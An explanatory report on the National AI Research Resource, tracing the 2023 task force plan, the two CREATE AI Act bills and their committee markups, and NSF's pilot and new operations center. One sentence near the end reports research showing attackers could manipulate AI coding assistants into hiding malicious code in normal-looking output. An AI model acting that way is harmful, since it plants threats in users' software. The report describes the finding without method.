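# The House Science Committee, the National AI Research Resource and the CREATE AI Act

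## 2020 to January 2023: Congress orders a plan and the task force delivers it

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a plan for a shared national system of computing, data, software, models and training, meant mainly for researchers outside the large technology companies. Congress ordered the plan in 2020, and a federal task force delivered it in January 2023. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, launched a trial version in January 2024. Two bills, both called the CREATE AI Act, would write the NAIRR into permanent law. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the Science Committee) approved one in September 2024 and the other in June 2026. According to the latest reports, neither had become law.

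### The case for public research computing

Few universities can afford the specialized chips, electricity and data needed to train a large AI model. The NAIRR Task Force's plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), cites estimates of about $50,000 to train a language model with 110 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns) and about $1.6 million for one with 1.5 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

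Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%, and academia on its own produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The count comes from a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. The list's criteria, which include state-of-the-art results, favor developers with the most computing power.

The campaign for a national AI research resource began at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which in 2020 called for a "National Research Cloud" that would give academics affordable computing and access to datasets held by agencies such as Medicare. In Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020), the institute's co-director John Etchemendy described the position of a researcher at a college in a state like Kansas: "there's no way for you to ...".

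The argument for public computing went beyond cost. In *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, published in The Hill, Daniel Ho, Jennifer King, Russell Wald and Christopher Wan, all of Stanford, wrote that new PhDs were twice as likely to choose a company as a university, whereas a decade earlier they had been equally likely to choose either. Managers at companies decide what is studied and can veto its release. They argued that public computing would let outsiders build, question and audit AI systems, and would draw in the social sciences and humanities. King had described the aim to Stanford HAI as "publicly funded, publicly focused research projects".

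The task force also argued for the NAIRR on grounds of diversity, hoping that wider access to computing would bring more people from underrepresented groups into the field. Of the AI doctorates that US residents earned in 2020, 7% went to Hispanic graduates and 2% to Black graduates. The link between computing access and diversity is weaker than the one between money and model size, because many things besides computing time affect who earns a doctorate. The task force did ask for an outside evaluator to compare results with what would have happened without the NAIRR.

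### How a bill becomes law, and how it gets money

The Science Committee has jurisdiction over NSF and much other civilian federal research, so a bill to set up the NAIRR goes there first. If the chair takes up the bill, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House. Members often work from a substitute, an amendment that replaces the bill's entire text.

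After a committee approves a bill at markup, House leaders must still give it time on the floor, where uncontroversial measures usually pass under a shortcut that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. A bill that cannot get through on its own can be added to a larger one that Congress is expected to pass, such as the annual defense authorization.

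Even then the program may have no money. An authorization sets up a program and may cap its funding, but the money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that other committees write, normally every year.

### Two bills and a defense act

On March 12, 2020, Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the Science Committee, and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, its senior Republican, introduced the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, a bill to coordinate AI research across the government. The task force came from a narrower bill, the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020*. Anna Eshoo, Anthony Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill introduced it on June 4, and Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich offered a companion bill, as MeriTalk reported. Under the proposal, experts from universities, government and industry would work out how to build, govern and pay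 for a national research cloud. The House referred both bills to the Science Committee.

Both ideas became law through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021. At the House Armed Services Committee's markup, Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, offered an amendment that drew on the AI initiative bill from Johnson and Lucas, the Science Committee's leaders, according to the House Science Committee (2020). The task force bill went into the same package, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Armed Services Committee Proposes $740.5B NDAA to Establish National Cloud*, and Armed Services approved the package unanimously. The House passed the final version in December 2020, and it became law in January 2021.

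Congress asked the task force first to determine whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and then to propose a roadmap. The roadmap had to cover nine topics, including goals and measures of success, an agency to run the system, a form of governance, barriers to using government datasets, security, privacy and civil rights, and a way to sustain the system with federal money and private partners. The task force could only make recommendations and was to disband within 90 days of its final report.

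The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and NSF launched the task force in June 2021, and each supplied a co-chair. It had 12 seats, which the White House described as equally divided among government, academia and private organizations. Manish Parashar replaced Erwin Gianchandani as NSF's co-chair in October 2021, and Tess deBlanc-Knowles replaced Lynne Parker as OSTP's in August 2022. The other members included Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford institute that had started the campaign; Dan Stanzione, who ran the Texas Advanced Computing Center; Oren Etzioni of the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI; and Andrew Moore, who headed AI at Google Cloud.

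The task force held 11 public meetings and consulted 65 experts. Its first request for information, in July 2021, drew 84 responses, and a second, on the May 2022 interim report, drew about two dozen. There was little public interest outside the field. A listening session in June 2022 had 48 attendees, eight of whom spoke, and a meeting scheduled for two hours ended after 55 minutes. The members voted on the final report on January 13, 2023, and OSTP released it on January 24.

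### The design

The NAIRR Task Force answered yes to both of Congress's questions and set four goals: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve the country's capacity for AI research, and advance trustworthy AI. The main users would be researchers, teachers and students at American universities, nonprofits and public agencies, plus small businesses with federal research grants. Larger companies could have only limited access, and only for research in the public interest.

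These users would reach a federation of separately owned resources through a single online portal. The federation would include ordinary servers, computing clusters, supercomputers and commercial cloud services, as well as datasets, software, training materials and testbeds (environments for trying out AI applications). At least one machine would need to be able to train a model with a trillion parameters.

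The harder question was who should be in charge. A single agency would have given the system one clear owner, but the members feared that such an agency would serve its own mission and neglect researchers whom other agencies fund. They borrowed a model from the country's shared synchrotrons and neutron sources, in which one agency looks after the core of a facility and partners pay for the experimental stations around it. For the NAIRR the work would divide as follows:

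- A Steering Committee of senior officials from the agencies with large AI research programs would set strategy and choose which resources came in. Some later bills have a similar body, the Steering Subcommittee.
- A Program Management Office of 8 to 10 federal staff, inside NSF, would run the competition to choose the operator and then supervise it.
- The Operating Entity, a non-governmental organization or consortium, would run the NAIRR from day to day: the portal, the rules of access, user support and the technical work of joining the parts together.
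- Resource providers at universities, national laboratories and companies would own and run most of the hardware and data.

Boards on science, technology and ethics would advise the operator, as would a committee of users. An earlier draft had also given the operator a board of directors, but the task force members dropped it because they feared two overseers would issue conflicting orders. A majority of the members, but not all, favored NSF as the administrative home.

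The plan divided the funding as well as the work. NSF would receive money for the operator, while Congress would give the much larger sum for computing and data to several agencies separately. This arrangement looks fragile because each agency would have to request its share in its own budget every year to keep the resource fully funded.

Researchers could get computing time in two ways. A federal agency would give credits to the scientists it supports, for instance as part of a research grant, up to a cap that depended partly on what the agency had contributed. Researchers could also apply to the Operating Entity. A request for about $1,000 worth of computing, enough for a class of students for a semester, would need only a simple form, and staff would answer within two weeks. Expert panels would meet every quarter to review larger projects. The operator's leaders would keep 5 to 10% of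 all resources in reserve for emergencies such as the early months of COVID-19. Anyone who needed more than the free allocation might be able to buy additional computing time.

To protect privacy, the task force proposed two zones with different rules. NAIRR-Open would follow open science practices, with a single sign-on and light controls. NAIRR-Secure would hold legally protected data, such as health records, in closed environments. Five checks would cover the project, the people, the setting, the data and whatever leaves the system. All users would take annual training on privacy and civil rights. A public register would list each project with its data and methods, and the operator would quarantine datasets with legal or discrimination problems.

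These rules cover entry and use, but they provide less control over a model that has left the system. In their joint comment, *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021), the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups that study technology's social effects, had warned early on that a company could take an academic model and, behind corporate secrecy, put it to uses its makers never intended. The groups also found no proven practice for opening sensitive government data to AI researchers, and wanted the NAIRR to wait until there was one. The task force chose to start with open data and add the secure zone later.

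The schedule had four phases. In the first year, Congress would authorize and fund the NAIRR, and NSF would choose the operator. The operator would then hire staff, write policies and sign up the first providers. It would open the portal with a basic set of resources within nine months of its award, no later than 21 months after the program's launch. The NAIRR would reach steady operation by the fourth year. Because this schedule depended on Congress, the task force also proposed a pilot on existing federal systems that could start sooner, and NSF started it in 2024.

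### The budget

The estimate came to about $2.6 billion over six years.

| | Resource providers | Operating Entity | Outside evaluation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $375 million | $70 million | $5 million | $450 million |
| Each of years 2 to 6 | $375 million | $60 million | $5 million | $440 million |
| Six years | $2.25 billion | $370 million | $30 million | $2.65 billion |

Computing hardware ages fast, so under the largest budget item the agencies would spend $750 million every two years on a new group of at least six providers, each with a six-year life. Three rounds would cost $2.25 billion and fund at least 18 providers. After that, about a third of the system would turn over every two years. No provider could receive more than $200 million, of which roughly $90 million would buy equipment and $110 million would run it. The task force budgeted $55 million to $65 million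 a year for the operator, with some extra in the first year to build the portal and prepare data.

The members based these figures on one agency's spending on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021, adjusted because demand had exceeded supply. Meeting that demand would have cost a little over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or $53 million per thousand. They then allowed for growth and added data, software and training. The method assumes that a typical NAIRR user needs about as much computing as a typical scientist on an existing research machine.

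The plan was reasonable for serving many people with modest needs, but not for competing with the largest companies. At opening, the system would supply 48 to 60 million hours a year on computers with four graphics processors each. The task force said this could support either 50,000 researchers with 1,000 hours apiece, or 25,000 researchers plus up to 40 teams working on problems the size of GPT-3. One GPT-3-sized project would therefore take the place of about 625 ordinary users. GPT-3 was more than two years old when the plan came out. Capacity would later triple, but each project of that size would still displace as many users.

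The members also drafted a bill that would authorize $440 million a year for fiscal 2023 through 2028, close to the $430 million a year in the 2024 bill.

### The dispute over commercial clouds

The most basic objection came while the task force was still gathering comments. In a joint comment of October 1, 2021, Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker of AI Now and Brittany Smith of Data & Society advised against shared computing infrastructure altogether.

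AI Now Institute and Data & Society argued that only a few companies have computing on the scale that modern AI demands, and that those companies also supply the software tools and working environments researchers use. Any national resource would therefore have to rent from them in the short and medium term. They expected this to send public money to the firms whose dominance the NAIRR was supposed to offset, make researchers more dependent on those firms' products, and make the firms harder for regulators to confront. In FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, Whittaker called this "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" and noted that even the CIA rents its AI infrastructure from Amazon. The two organizations wanted the money to go to scholarships, social scientists in federal agencies, and forums where people harmed by AI could influence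 how it gets built.

Critics could quote one of the plan's own champions, Etchemendy, who had told *Science* that building something like a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. By October 2021, Stanford's position was more mixed. A white paper from HAI and the law school recommended investing in both public machines and commercial services, according to Route Fifty's *Driving AI innovation through a National Research Cloud* (2021). Ho and his colleagues wrote in The Hill that the government should start with credits for commercial clouds while building its own capacity for the long run. They argued for completing that public capacity because many universities had found commercial services three to eight times as expensive as their own systems. They answered the charge that the NAIRR would concentrate power in a few companies by saying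 that those companies already had it and that doing nothing would concentrate it further.

The two camps largely agreed about the first few years but disagreed about whether the public machines would ever follow, and whether the attempt was worth the subsidy in the meantime.

The task force's answer was to use a mix of providers. University centers and national laboratories would compete with companies for the same awards, no single award could exceed $200 million, and the new money could expand existing public sites. This answer has some merit, because the government had long experience with large machines. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was the world's most powerful supercomputer from 2018 to 2020. That record is hard to reconcile with the critics' claim that there was no plausible alternative to the big platforms.

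But the plan set no limit on the commercial share. The NAIRR Task Force left the balance to the outcome of the funding competitions, told the operator to negotiate discounted contracts with public clouds, and made commercial cloud services a required part of the system in its draft bill. Companies could also contribute computing or software in return for access to the NAIRR. Even publicly owned machines need chips from a supplier such as Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity by Stanford HAI's count.

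The critics' case is therefore a better argument for capping commercial spending than for building nothing, which would leave each university to rent from the same companies on its own. Myers West remained skeptical of the program's goals after the pilot had opened, as Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) reported.

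## July 2023 to January 2025: the first CREATE AI Act and its markup

Six months after the task force published its plan, members of both chambers introduced a bill to carry it out. Senators Martin Heinrich and Cory Booker, both Democrats, and Todd Young and Mike Rounds, both Republicans, filed S. 2714 on July 27, 2023. Four leaders of the congressional AI caucus, Democrats Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer and Republicans Michael McCaul and Jay Obernolte, filed the House version, H.R. 5077, on July 28, as Bloomberg Law reported in *AI Research Infrastructure Gains Bipartisan Congress Support* (2023). The two bills had nearly identical text. Eshoo and Heinrich had also sponsored the 2020 bills that led to the task force.

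The sponsors hoped for somewhat different things. In the announcement from Senator Cory Booker's office, Eshoo complained that only a few large technology companies had the computing AI research needs. Young wanted to "democratize AI safety research", and Rounds looked forward to a larger role for South Dakota's universities.

### The bill as introduced

H.R. 5077 gave NSF one year from enactment to set up the NAIRR. The NAIRR's governance followed the task force's design. The director of the White House's OSTP would chair an interagency Steering Subcommittee and choose its members. The subcommittee would approve the operating plan, request the budget and help pick the Operating Entity. NSF's Program Management Office would review the operator's performance at least once a year and replace it if the work was unsatisfactory. The task force had wanted 8 to 10 staff in this office, but the bill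 required only three full-time staff, according to the text in *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies.

The bill required the NAIRR to offer computing, data, training and testbeds, as far as appropriations allowed. The computing had to include commercial cloud services and a programming interface that let researchers use existing AI models. Like the task force's draft bill, it set no limit on the commercial share.

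The bill largely followed the task force's plan for eligibility. Academic, nonprofit and government users qualified, as did small businesses that had received federal funding. The funding condition could have excluded one of the bill's supporters, NewMexico.AI, a small company that said it could not afford the hardware to train models from scratch. The directors of NSF and OSTP could add further categories, so larger companies could still become eligible. The bill barred anyone who worked for, or was authorized to act for, the governments of China, Iran, North Korea or Russia.

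The operator could charge fees but had to keep a free tier whose size depended on appropriations and expected demand. Users who needed more could buy it at cost.

The bill also favored research on privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety, security and the trustworthiness of AI. It required the operator to consider these topics when deciding who received computing time, to devote "a significant percentage" of each year's computing to projects focused on them, and to give such projects priority when demand exceeded supply.

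These obligations were real but loose. The bill didn't specify the percentage, and its list of favored topics ended with any other topic that showed a project to be in the public interest. Medical or agricultural research might have counted, so an operator could have filled the reserved share while supporting very little work on safety.

H.R. 5077 authorized no sum of money.

### The markup of September 11, 2024

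The Science Committee marked up the bill more than 13 months after its introduction. NSF had already started its pilot in January 2024. Frank Lucas now chaired the committee, and Zoe Lofgren of California was its senior Democrat. They brought up nine AI bills together, covering subjects such as school curricula, advice for small businesses, the screening of synthetic DNA and a federal center for AI reliability. Lucas stressed that none of the nine imposed regulations.

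Lofgren told members that the two parties had already agreed on every bill and amendment, and asked them to keep their remarks short, according to the transcript Hendrix published in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (2024). The committee approved all nine bills by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted, but nobody spoke against H.R. 5077 or asked for a roll call on it. The committee's announcement quoted Lofgren calling the committee "an island of sanity" in Congress.

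Support for the bill in the wider House came mostly from Democrats, despite its bipartisan sponsorship. The science policy news service FYI lists 56 Democratic and 12 Republican cosponsors on its page *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Lofgren offered a substitute. Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, then amended it with changes that OSTP had requested. She described them as technical corrections. The draft needed some corrections of that kind, because it numbered two of the NAIRR's goals "(2)" and cited the wrong section for the advisory boards.

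### What the substitute would do

Lofgren said the new text would give NSF more flexibility and fit the program better into existing interagency structures. It would also encourage partnerships outside the federal government and outreach to groups underrepresented in science and engineering. Much of the flexibility came from shifting authority from the White House toward NSF.

The House Science Committee Democrats' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5077* (2024) removed the one-year deadline. NSF would establish the NAIRR only if Congress appropriated money and NSF's director determined that the pilot was successful. The substitute did not define success, set a date for the decision or involve an outside judge. Since NSF ran the pilot, its director would be judging the agency's own work and was unlikely to find that it had failed. But a director who did not want the program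 could stop it by never making the determination.

The directors of OSTP and NSF would co-chair the Steering Subcommittee with a representative of another member agency, who would change every year. The subcommittee could no longer approve the operating plan or request the budget, but it would review both and make recommendations, including on who should become the operator. It would keep some independent influence by evaluating the NAIRR's performance, publishing an annual report and overseeing a periodic outside assessment.

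The substitute also eliminated the Program Management Office and gave its work to NSF's director. NSF would choose the Operating Entity through a merit-reviewed competition, and the operator's tasks stayed much the same. The substitute dropped the explicit duty to replace an operator that performed badly, although NSF would still enforce the contract.

The list of resources changed little, but companies gained a more prominent role. The original bill had required only a process for accepting in-kind contributions, such as free computing time or software. The substitute directed NSF to seek partners that could provide them, including companies, universities and civil society groups. The annual report would summarize what agencies and, "as appropriate", industry partners had given.

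Eligibility stayed nearly the same, with US territories now expressly included. The foreign exclusion broadened to cover people who worked or acted for a "foreign country of concern" or a "foreign entity of concern". The Commerce Department can add countries to the first category, and the second includes organizations controlled by the governments of those countries. The exclusion depended on a person's employer or role, so a Chinese citizen at an American university could still qualify.

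NSF could set fees and keep the proceeds for the NAIRR, but it still had to offer a free tier. The outreach Lofgren had mentioned would serve students from kindergarten through college, with priority for underrepresented groups, including people in rural areas or with little access to computing.

The bill no longer had a section on scientific integrity, which had provided for guidance on the possible effects of NAIRR research and for anonymous reporting of violations of that guidance. Bonamici still praised the bill at the markup for supporting scientific integrity.

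### Safety research becomes optional

The committee's text weakened all three original rules on computing for safety and related research. It removed the reserved share and changed "shall" to "may" in the other two rules. NSF, acting through the operator, could consider how far a project related to safety, privacy, ethics and the other listed topics, and could give such projects priority when demand exceeded supply. An operator could therefore have complied with the law while giving safety no weight in any allocation.

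Other safety provisions remained binding. NSF had to set requirements for privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety and security, review applications against them, and audit the research. New users would receive training on the same subjects. The substitute also added the development and deployment of "robust, resilient and safe" AI to the NAIRR's goals. Unlike these provisions, which govern how people carry out their research, the weakened ones would have influenced what research received computing.

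Nobody mentioned the change during the debate on the bill. Lofgren's wish for flexibility is the closest thing to an explanation. The loss was smaller than it looks because the reserved share had been so vague, but the mandatory priority would have mattered in a system where applicants wanted more computing time than was available.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favored mandatory safety rules, welcomed the bill that same day. In *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024), it said the NAIRR would help researchers get the tools to evaluate large AI models. It endorsed the bills on DNA screening and AI reliability more strongly, and asked House leaders for prompt floor votes.

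### The money

The substitute authorized $430 million a year for fiscal 2025 through 2030, a total of $2.58 billion. That is about 97% of the $2.65 billion the task force had estimated.

The committee dropped the task force's plan to divide the funding among several agencies. The substitute authorized all the funding for NSF and let other agencies contribute from their own budgets. This was simpler and probably more reliable, though NSF would still need an appropriation every year.

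The sum was large compared with others approved that day. The AI reliability center would have received $10 million in total and the work on DNA screening $5 million a year, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024). But two weeks later the committee approved a bill with a larger sum, $1.1 billion, for small nuclear reactors.

Obernolte promised more than the bill's funding could deliver. He told the committee that the latest version of ChatGPT had cost more than $100 million to train, that the next generation of leading models would cost over $1 billion each, and that the bill would "fix that problem" for universities. By his own figures, the full six-year authorization would have paid for two such models and nothing else. The NAIRR could have supported a great deal of smaller-scale research and the study of existing models,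 but it would not have let universities keep pace with the leading AI companies.

### Who supported it

The House Science Committee's page *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google, IBM and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, among the bill's endorsers. Microsoft, Anthropic and Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, had backed the bill when it was introduced. So had former members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, including Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Andrew Moore, who had served on the NAIRR task force. The former commission members urged Congress to fund the NAIRR as well as authorize it.

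Several of these supporters sell services that the bill required the NAIRR to offer. Google, Microsoft and IBM sell cloud computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models through programming interfaces. Because these companies stood to gain customers, their endorsements are weak evidence that the program was well designed. The endorsements are consistent with the warning from AI Now and Data & Society about a subsidy to the largest companies, although a company might also support the bill because it hires the researchers the NAIRR would train. The substitute did not settle that dispute, since it still had no cap on commercial spending.

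### The Senate committee's version

The Senate Commerce Committee had approved its own rewrite of S. 2714 on July 31, 2024, six weeks before the House markup. The two committees started from nearly identical bills but produced very different versions.

| | As introduced, July 2023 | Senate committee, July 2024 | House substitute, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When NSF must act | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of enactment | If its director finds the pilot successful and money is available |
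| Role of other agencies | Steering Subcommittee approves the operating plan | NSF consults agencies on an existing AI committee | Steering Subcommittee makes recommendations |
| Supervision inside NSF | Program Management Office, at least three staff | Program Management Office, no minimum staff | NSF's director |
| Computing for safety and related research | Mandatory reserved share and priority | No reserved share or priority | Optional priority, no reserved share |
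| Authorized sum | None | None | $430 million a year, fiscal 2025 to 2030 |

The Senate committee thus went further than the House in removing preferences for safety research, but it kept the mandatory reviews and audits. It added a public list of every project that used the NAIRR and a policy of encouraging open-source software, according to the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2024). It also opened the NAIRR to Congress and to agencies of the legislative and judicial branches.

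The committee sent the bill to the full Senate without a written report explaining why it left out a sum, according to Congress Docket's *CREATE AI Act of 2024*. The omission seems odd given that the AI roadmap Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had released in May set a goal of $32 billion a year for AI work outside defense (Axios, 2024).

### Why neither bill became law

After the House markup, Axios described the CREATE AI Act as ready for floor action in both chambers, but neither chamber voted on it. H.R. 5077 went no further than the Science Committee, and the Senate committee did not formally report S. 2714 until December 17. Both bills expired when the Congress ended on January 3, 2025. BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act of 2024* lists the Senate bill as dead on that date.

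Republicans won the Senate in the November election and were on course to keep the House. On November 12, Axios (2024) reported that 24 legislative days were left in the year and that Republicans had little reason to make deals with Democrats when they could wait until they had control.

That left the annual defense authorization act, the same kind of bill that had established the task force. The CREATE AI Act was on a list of possible additions, according to *Startup News Digest 12/06/24* (2024) from Engine, a group that represents startups. Negotiators released the final defense text on December 7 without it. The law firm K&L Gates, in *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025), described the defense act as the expected last vehicle for AI bills in that Congress. Axios (2024) reported that a separate AI package Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson had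 been negotiating did not materialize either.

The reasons for leaving the bill out are less certain. Schumer said that he and Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, and that Senate Republicans walked away after the election. This is one party leader's account of the other's conduct, though Axios gave it some support by reporting that a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz, had kept several AI measures out of must-pass bills. Cruz, the incoming chair of the Commerce Committee, saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

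Axios gave the example of a bill to authorize the government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz may have objected to the NAIRR on the same grounds, since the pilot came from a Biden executive order, but that is an inference. Republicans helped write and sponsor the CREATE AI Act, which counts somewhat against it.

Money may also have been an obstacle. The House committee had authorized $2.58 billion and the Senate committee nothing, so negotiators would have had to settle the difference in a few weeks. When Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced the bill in March 2025, Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025) presented it as an attempt to ease the funding burden by inviting the private sector to help. That suggests cost had been a concern, but the 2024 substitute had already directed NSF to seek contributions from companies. Nobody involved is on record saying that cost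 stopped the first bill.

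## January 2024 to late 2026: the NSF pilot and its operations center

Congress had not passed a law to set up the NAIRR, so the pilot began with a presidential order. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot. NSF met with other agencies, academics and companies on November 7 to start designing it. The pilot opened in January 2024, while the first CREATE AI Act was still in committee.

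An executive order cannot appropriate money, so NSF built the pilot from machines it already funded, resources from other agencies, and donations. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* called the pilot a "proof of concept" that would attract the investment a full NAIRR needed.

### Who supplies what

Ten other agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations joined NSF at the launch. By spring 2026 there were 13 other agencies and 28 outside partners, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

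NSF supplies computing time on supercomputers that it funds at universities. The Department of Energy offered time on Summit, the Oak Ridge supercomputer, and on experimental AI hardware at Argonne National Laboratory. Most of the other agencies contribute data or advice. The Department of Agriculture offers its Census of Agriculture, for example, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology advises on testing and risk.

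Companies contribute cloud computing, access to models, software and training. The largest contributions with a dollar value on NSF's list are $30 million from NVIDIA, including $24 million of cloud computing, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic offered 10 researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model. NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company that joined later, had promised one million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips.

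NSF organized the pilot into four parts:

- NAIRR Open, now called NAIRR for Research, gives researchers access to computing, data and models through one portal.
- NAIRR Secure, which the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead, explores closed environments for sensitive data such as health records.
- NAIRR Software, now NAIRR Data and Models, works on making tools and data from different providers compatible.
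- NAIRR Classroom supports courses and training.

The task force had also planned an open zone and a secure one, but its secure zone would have applied the same checks everywhere. In the pilot, privacy and security protections vary by provider.

### From proposal to computing time

Researchers and teachers at American universities, nonprofits and public agencies can apply, as can small businesses with federal grants, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The pilot provides computing but no research funding, so applicants need another source of money for salaries and other costs.

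An applicant writes a proposal of up to three pages that explains the research goal, calculates how much computing the project needs and describes the team's experience. At least two reviewers assess whether the project fits the pilot's priorities, is technically feasible, is ready to start and needs the resources. Reviews happen about once a month. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful proposals to particular machines or services, and may change the amount. Applicants hear back within three months and get access one to three weeks later, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026).

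Dahan and colleagues give a sample request for a class of 150 students, each of whom needs a large graphics processor (GPU) for 10 hours a week over two weeks for a final project. The request totals 3,000 GPU hours, where a GPU hour is one hour on one processor.

An early call expected researchers to finish within six months, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*. Researchers now have 12 months. A newer option gives small projects up to three months on one system, with a decision within two weeks.

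The first call emphasized "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI," with health care, the environment and education as secondary priorities, according to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot*. The first 35 projects, announced in May 2024, included work on the safety of language models and on privacy. Others used AI to map damage to permafrost or identify crop pests. NSF-funded systems hosted 27 of the projects and Energy Department systems the other eight, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024).

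The pilot still supports research on AI security, but it no longer puts safety first. Dahan and colleagues listed six research priorities in January 2026, most of them about using AI in science or building AI tools. One included "interpretability, security and trust", but none mentioned safety by name. The House committee's 2024 text had similarly made priority for safety research optional.

### Activity, demand and results

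At launch, NSF expected to support roughly 100 to 400 projects, according to MeriTalk. The pilot has since exceeded that range. The figures below come from NSF; *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, a presentation by Antypas (2025), whose office runs the pilot; and *One Year In*, an account by OpenMined, a nonprofit partner.

| Date | Supported since launch | Source |
|---|---|---|
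| February 2025 | Over 250 research projects and 22 classroom awards | OpenMined |
| April 2025 | 350 approved projects | Antypas |
| September 2025 | Over 400 research teams and educators | NSF |
| Spring 2026 | Over 600 research teams and 6,000 students | NSF |
| September 2026 | Over 800 research projects | NSF |

The categories differ slightly, but the growth is clear. All of these figures measure how many people or projects got access, not what the research achieved.

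Demand was well above supply. OpenMined reported that by February 2025 applicants had requested nearly 100 million GPU hours. The federally supported systems that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026 had about 3,500 NVIDIA GPUs of various ages. Running continuously for a year, these GPUs would provide about 31 million hours, and the pilot shares some of the systems with another NSF program. Requests somewhat overstate need because applicants do not pay for the time. Still, by April 2025 the pilot had received over 600 requests and approved 350 projects, and 80% of the partners' resources were in use.

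Antypas reported that researchers, who were short of computing power, also lacked large datasets in their fields and spent much of their effort preparing the data they had. NSF says it later selected ten datasets for the pilot.

Evidence of research results comes mostly from individual projects. Researchers at Cornell used the pilot to train and test AI models in KnotGym, a simulated environment where models tie and untie ropes. The models handled simple untying well but did worse as knots became more complex. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into hiding malicious code in output that looked normal.

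NSF chose these examples for its two-year update, and they cannot show what the same researchers would have done without the pilot. The task force had proposed an outside evaluator to answer that question. Antypas also said that a full NAIRR would need both short-term and long-term assessments. The 2024 House bill required NSF's director to find the pilot "successful", and without such assessments that finding would have rested largely on user counts.

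### What it costs

The pilot has cost the government little. Around mid-2025, UIDP, a group that connects universities and companies, put NSF's investment at $30 million and industry's in-kind contributions at another $80 million a year. The task force had asked for about $440 million a year in federal money. The industry figure is a less reliable measure of value than the federal one, because donated cloud time or software is worth less to a researcher who would not have bought it at full price.

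Reaching the task force's scale would take a great deal of new money. NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which runs the pilot along with many other computing programs, had $249 million in fiscal 2025 (NSF 2026). The $430 million a year in the 2024 House bill was over 70% more than that.

The White House has instead proposed cutting NSF's budget by 54%, to $3.9 billion, in its fiscal 2027 request, with substantial cuts to AI programs, according to the university association AAU. The same request included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, R&D World reported. The request suggests that the administration would rather build large public AI machines at the Energy Department than at NSF, though Congress does not have to follow it.

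### From Biden's order to Trump's plan

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The pilot's program office was responsible for carrying out that order, according to NAIRR Pilot. The pilot continued, and the revocation did not cut off its resources because it relied on NSF's regular budget and voluntary contributions. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, NSF said it would keep supporting the pilot.

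The task force had wanted to increase the diversity of talent in AI, whereas NSF's current goal is to expand the AI workforce. The new administration still endorsed the basic idea of the NAIRR. Its AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, recommended working with leading technology companies to give researchers more computing, models and data through the NAIRR pilot. The plan also called for a "lean and sustainable" operation to run the NAIRR.

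The pilot had been due to expire in January 2026, according to Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. In September 2025 NSF invited proposals for a center to take over the pilot's operations. On September 1, 2026, it announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego would lead the NAIRR Operations Center, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at UT Austin.

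The award is $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. In its announcement, NSF gave the center these duties:

- coordinate the organizations that provide resources
- connect their computing, data, models and tools
- run the national portal
- train and support users
- gather suggestions from researchers
- move suitable parts of the pilot into a long-term system

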